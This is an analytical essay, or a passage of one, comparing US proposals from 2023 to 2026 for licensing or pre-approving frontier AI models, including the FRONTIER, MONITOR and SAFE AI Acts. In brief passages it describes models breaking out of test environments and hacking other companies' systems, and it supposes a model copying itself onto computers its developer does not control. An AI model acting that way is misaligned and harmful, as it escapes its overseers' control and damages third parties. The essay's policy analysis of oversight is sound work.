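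Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, a problem that money alone would not solve. If nobody could measure the risks, he said, the whole regulatory apparatus would become "a rubber stamp." As an example of these risks, he cited Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts, which found that models could already supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make biological weapons, though unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of it within two or three years.

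### The idea without the bill

In a Senate floor speech on June 21, between the two hearings, Bennet welcomed Schumer's plans for a wider debate on AI but said that an expert agency was "the best solution" and that he believed others would come to agree. In a comparison that went further than his bill, he said Congress leaves it to the FDA to "approve or disapprove new drugs" because the FDA has the expertise. His office published excerpts from the speech.

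By the July hearing, Blumenthal had come to agree that "some kind of regulatory agency" was necessary. He listed licensing for companies engaged in high-risk AI development among the ideas gaining support in both parties. He cared little whether the new body was an "administration" or an "office" as long as it had resources and real enforcement power, and he wanted it to fund research on countermeasures as well as write rules. He also adopted part of Hawley's argument, saying that agencies often become captives of their industries and that private lawsuits are a good check on that.

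The witnesses mostly supported him. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called for licenses and argued that only an agency could adapt the rules, because nobody knew what rules would be needed in two or three years. Russell also supported licensing but put more weight on forced recalls. The government would take a system off the market if it broke certain rules, until the company could show that it would never break them again. Amodei wanted mandatory tests before release and didn't mind whether a new or existing agency ran them, as long as it happened fast. He hoped to have testing in place by 2025 or 2026, a tight schedule for a commission that still needed a statute, confirmed members and a staff.

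Amodei also identified a weakness in any plan that relies on recalls or on Graham's power to revoke a license. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it or cut off a user, but it loses that control once it publishes the model for anyone to download. Revoking its license would not bring the copies back, so the decision that matters for such models is the one made before release.

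Nobody mentioned the Bennet–Welch bill at the July hearing. Booker and Welch were not listed as present then or at the September 12 hearing, where Blumenthal presented a framework that he and Hawley had written. It included a licensing regime and an independent oversight body. Hawley still doubted the companies' intentions, but he was now proposing the kind of regulator he had questioned in May.

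Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, endorsed licenses for the most advanced models and for high-risk uses. He compared them to a driver's license at the September hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025). He also repeated part of Montgomery's argument, saying that no single agency could handle everything and that the FDA, for instance, should keep approving drugs and should itself learn to assess AI. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned that companies turn audits and assessments into box-checking, and wanted Congress to ask whether some systems should exist at all. Kennedy thought the Senate was not nearly ready to write a comprehensive bill and would more likely take "baby steps."

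A week later, after Schumer's first private forum on AI, Bennet wrote to him to propose the Commission again. The letter compared the Commission to the FCC and the SEC and listed its powers. Licensing was still not among them, although Welch had told Altman four months earlier that an AI system should need a license.

### OpenAI's retreat from licensing

OpenAI's support for licensing did not last. In March 2025, in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the company asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. That May, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, which had received the Bennet–Welch bill two years earlier. When its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, Altman said it would be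 "disastrous."

Cruz's wording encouraged that answer, and the system he described was broader than a license for a handful of very capable models would be. But Altman had told Kennedy in 2023 that models should have to pass specific tests before release and that an agency should license the companies' most capable work. Both are forms of prior approval. By May 2025, Altman's 2023 testimony was no longer good evidence that OpenAI would accept prior approval.

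## Proposals that do require a license or approval

A licensing law has to specify who needs a license, what triggers the requirement, what safety standard applies, what evidence would meet that standard, how long the agency has to decide, and when it can revoke the license. The 2023 bill specifies none of this, so Congress would have to add more than one sentence to make the Commission a licensing agency. The proposals that do require a license or another form of approval specify some of these terms and leave the rest to the regulator.

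### The elements of a licensing law

A license can cover a company, like a bank charter, or a product, like the FDA's approval of a drug. Licensing companies requires fewer decisions and lets the regulator assess security and management as a whole. Licensing models lets the regulator assess the system that might cause harm, but the regulator must then decide on every release, and the law must define when an updated model counts as a new one.

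A requirement for a license or approval can depend on a model's scale or its capabilities. Altman preferred capabilities, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A law that requires permission before training therefore has to base its threshold on computing power or spending.

The standard could require that a model be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe or, as Marcus proposed, that its benefits outweigh its harms. Either way, the statute has to assign the burden of proof. When the evidence is weak, a model stays off the market if the developer must prove safety, but can be released if the agency must prove danger.

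Deadlines can shift the burden too. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a new medicine 60 days after applying unless the government objected. Congress reversed that default in 1962, and since then drugmakers have had to wait for the FDA's approval.

Finally, an agency might withdraw a license as a safety measure, because of new evidence about a model, or as a punishment for misconduct by the model's owner. The proposals of 2023 did not all refer to the same kind of withdrawal.

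### Two proposals from 2023

Graham, who had asked in May for a regulator like the one for nuclear power, introduced a bill with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on July 27. According to LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023), the bill would amend the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, and create a commission to regulate platforms on competition, transparency, privacy and national security. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and it got no further.

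Among the proposals that require a license, the Warren–Graham bill is the most similar to the Bennet–Welch bill. Dominant platforms would need a license to operate, and the commission could revoke it for repeated and egregious illegal conduct. But because the requirement depends on dominance, a startup with a dangerous model would not need a license, while a dominant online marketplace would need one even if it used no AI. Revocation would also be an awkward penalty, because shutting down a service that hundreds of millions of people use would hurt them as well as the company.

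The framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 was a one-page outline for regulating AI itself, with no statutory text. Developers would have to register with an independent oversight body if they built "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to run programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

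These conditions concern the company's conduct more than the model's safety. The outline required testing but did not specify a result that a model had to achieve, and it gave the oversight body no deadline. The two senators' later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, moved the work to the Energy Department and barred developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in the department's testing program. It did not require a particular test result either.

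### The bills of 2026

By then, policy had mostly moved away from licenses. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish their own safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act started from that consensus. Representative Jay Obernolte (R-CA) introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Representative Lori Trahan (D-MA) as a cosponsor (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

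According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version covers any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body that continually assesses whether they control catastrophic risks well enough.

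The bill requires a license only for verifiers. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model, but does not have to wait for approval. A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

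A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The government would therefore have to prove danger every three months, whereas an applicant for a license has to prove safety before starting. Defying an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

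The July summary lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the computing threshold by rule but mentions no power to lower it. This looks like a mistake, since Altman had told the Senate that such a threshold would need to fall.

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November, which Obernolte has not formally joined. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals and finds it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, but none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. As recently as September, Senate negotiators had been working on a draft that would both let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to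 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The MONITOR Act is the only true licensing bill among them. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement Hashim and colleagues call "a full-on licensing regime." They add that the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Private verifiers would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

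The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger."

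Beyond licensing, the draft would let the government require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. The government could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. A license for each finished model would not cover either requirement.

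Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, though the emergency power would begin almost at once. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long after 18 months. At the slower average pace of 2019 to 2025, they would be about six times as long.

| Proposal | Who regulates | What is covered | When government acts | What it can forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
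| Bennet–Welch bill (2023) | Five-member commission | Digital platforms, perhaps including chatbots | After adopting rules | Conduct that breaks the act or its rules |
| Warren–Graham bill (2023) | New commission | Platforms, with licenses for dominant ones | At licensing and after misconduct | Operating without a license |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Independent oversight body | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | At licensing, with audits | Developing covered models without a license |
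| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Commerce Department | Models above 10²⁶ training operations | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use, for renewable periods |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Commerce Department | Advanced AI models | Before release | Release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | Commerce Department | Frontier models | Before internal or external deployment, and in emergencies | Dangerous releases and growth in capabilities beyond set bounds |

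### Why the Commerce Department

The sponsors have said more about what the regulator would do than about why it belongs in the Commerce Department. Trahan's office addressed the choice of agency in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which covers the Great American AI Act, the longer discussion draft that came before the FRONTIER Act. The office named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as lead administrator but did not argue for Commerce over another department.

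The likely reason is that CAISI already exists. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the center and that the discussion draft would have written it into law. Expanding an office is faster than waiting for the Senate to confirm three commissioners. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times its existing $15 million, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. Bennet's Commission would have started with the same amount to oversee most of the internet.

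Commerce also exists to promote American business, which makes it a poor fit for a job that may require blocking a company's most valuable product. Congress faced the same conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which it broke up in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The breakup created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Graham holds up as a model.

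Other 2026 bills would rely on Cabinet departments instead of a commission. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The secretaries of these departments would not be independent of the president, and since *Slaughter*, Bennet's commissioners probably would not be either. But a commission would still need a majority vote to approve or block a model, while a secretary can decide alone.

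### Harms that no later order can undo

The argument for requiring approval before release is that some harms cannot be reversed. Amodei's example was a model that anyone can download. A model that has copied itself onto computers its developer does not control would be just as hard to recall. Anderljung and colleagues added in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what it is releasing. Fines and lawsuits come too late to prevent such harms, and an emergency order helps only if someone notices the danger in time.

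This argument depends heavily on the quality of the review, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a review would catch half of all such models. The review then prevents an expected loss of $500 million, which must be weighed against the cost of delaying every safe model. If the review catches none of the dangerous models, it prevents no loss, however large the possible disaster. The benefit of the license also includes only disasters that an emergency order would not have prevented.

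Release may be too late to check a model. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." Those failures happened during testing, so a license for release would not have prevented them. The SAFE AI Act's tests come earlier, before internal deployment, but they would still not cover everything that can go wrong during training and evaluation.

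### Whether tests can support a decision

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. Unlike a drug with a fixed formula, a model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and several companies may share responsibility for the result. Drug regulators also know roughly which harms to look for, whereas nobody can confidently list the possible harms of AI, let alone assign them probabilities. But Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could eventually make approval workable.

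In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha and colleagues compared licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. They similarly doubted that regulators had either the technical methods or the institutional capacity to run a licensing system well.

The 2026 bills partly address this. The FRONTIER Act counts later modifications toward its computing threshold and requires the Under Secretary to define which ones are substantial, so a developer could not escape its duties by calling a new model an update. There has been less progress on measurement. Carpenter and Ezell hoped that abilities would become easier to measure, but METR found that some are getting harder to measure.

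Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is "hard to measure" and that writing perfect rules and freezing them would fail. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for outcomes. However, the developer chooses and pays the verifier, and may prefer a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this risk by requiring federal licenses for verifiers and yearly reports to Congress on their independence.

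The private market for this checking also hardly exists. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must therefore do the work itself at first and hand it over gradually, if at all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so few that government testing would be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. That supports the SAFE AI Act's choice of evaluators over MONITOR's.

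The institute was assessing a blueprint that let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, much like the 1938 drug law. It warned that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity." Making developers wait for a decision does not remove the problem, because an understaffed agency would then delay safe models and come under heavy pressure to approve them. An agency that cannot yet judge models well can still refuse a license to a company with poor security or no testing program. This is a point in favor of the Blumenthal–Hawley approach, although its conditions were modest.

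### Incumbents

Tom Wheeler, whose proposal for a digital agency shaped Bennet's bill, still supported a new agency in *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation*, a 2023 Brookings Institution article. However, he was wary of licenses, partly because they could protect the companies already in the lead. Guha and colleagues shared this concern.

Tiers based on size reduce this risk. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a new developer could train a very capable model and have to do little more than publish a report and give notice of serious incidents until its spending reached $1 billion. This leaves room for challengers, but the companies with the least experience of managing dangerous models also face the lightest checks. The emergency power covers all developers, and it is the main safeguard when a developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.

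If leading developers saw a license mainly as protection from competitors, they would probably be lobbying harder for one. A top OpenAI executive endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but Altman had by then called European-style prior approval "disastrous." Anthropic circulated a draft bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged weaker still and arguably an obstacle to stopping a dangerous release.

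### Permission to publish

Requiring a license to release a model may amount to requiring a license to speak. American courts are deeply suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed such a system only with strict safeguards. The censor must bear the burden of proof and decide within a short fixed period, and a court must promptly make the final decision.

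The closest precedent concerns encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a license to publish encryption source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new ruling. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

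Model weights fit the second case better because they are billions of numbers that people download to run and nobody reads for their ideas. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study would have a stronger First Amendment claim than a company selling access to a chatbot.

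The legal risk of a licensing requirement would depend largely on its standard. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would carry less risk, because the test concerns what the model enables people to do. The law firm Pillsbury, summarizing the May 2023 hearing, described a much riskier version, in which an agency would define "harmful" output and certify that developers had built models with those values in mind. Courts would probably treat this as official control over opinions, and Altman's suggested threshold for persuasive ability would raise a similar problem.

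Procedural safeguards would matter as well. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have several of those from *Freedman*, including short time limits, a burden of proof on the government and access to a federal court. A law that requires approval before every release needs them more, because it restrains every covered model, including the safe ones. Such a law would be most vulnerable if it had a vague standard and no deadline, because an official could then stop a publication by not answering.
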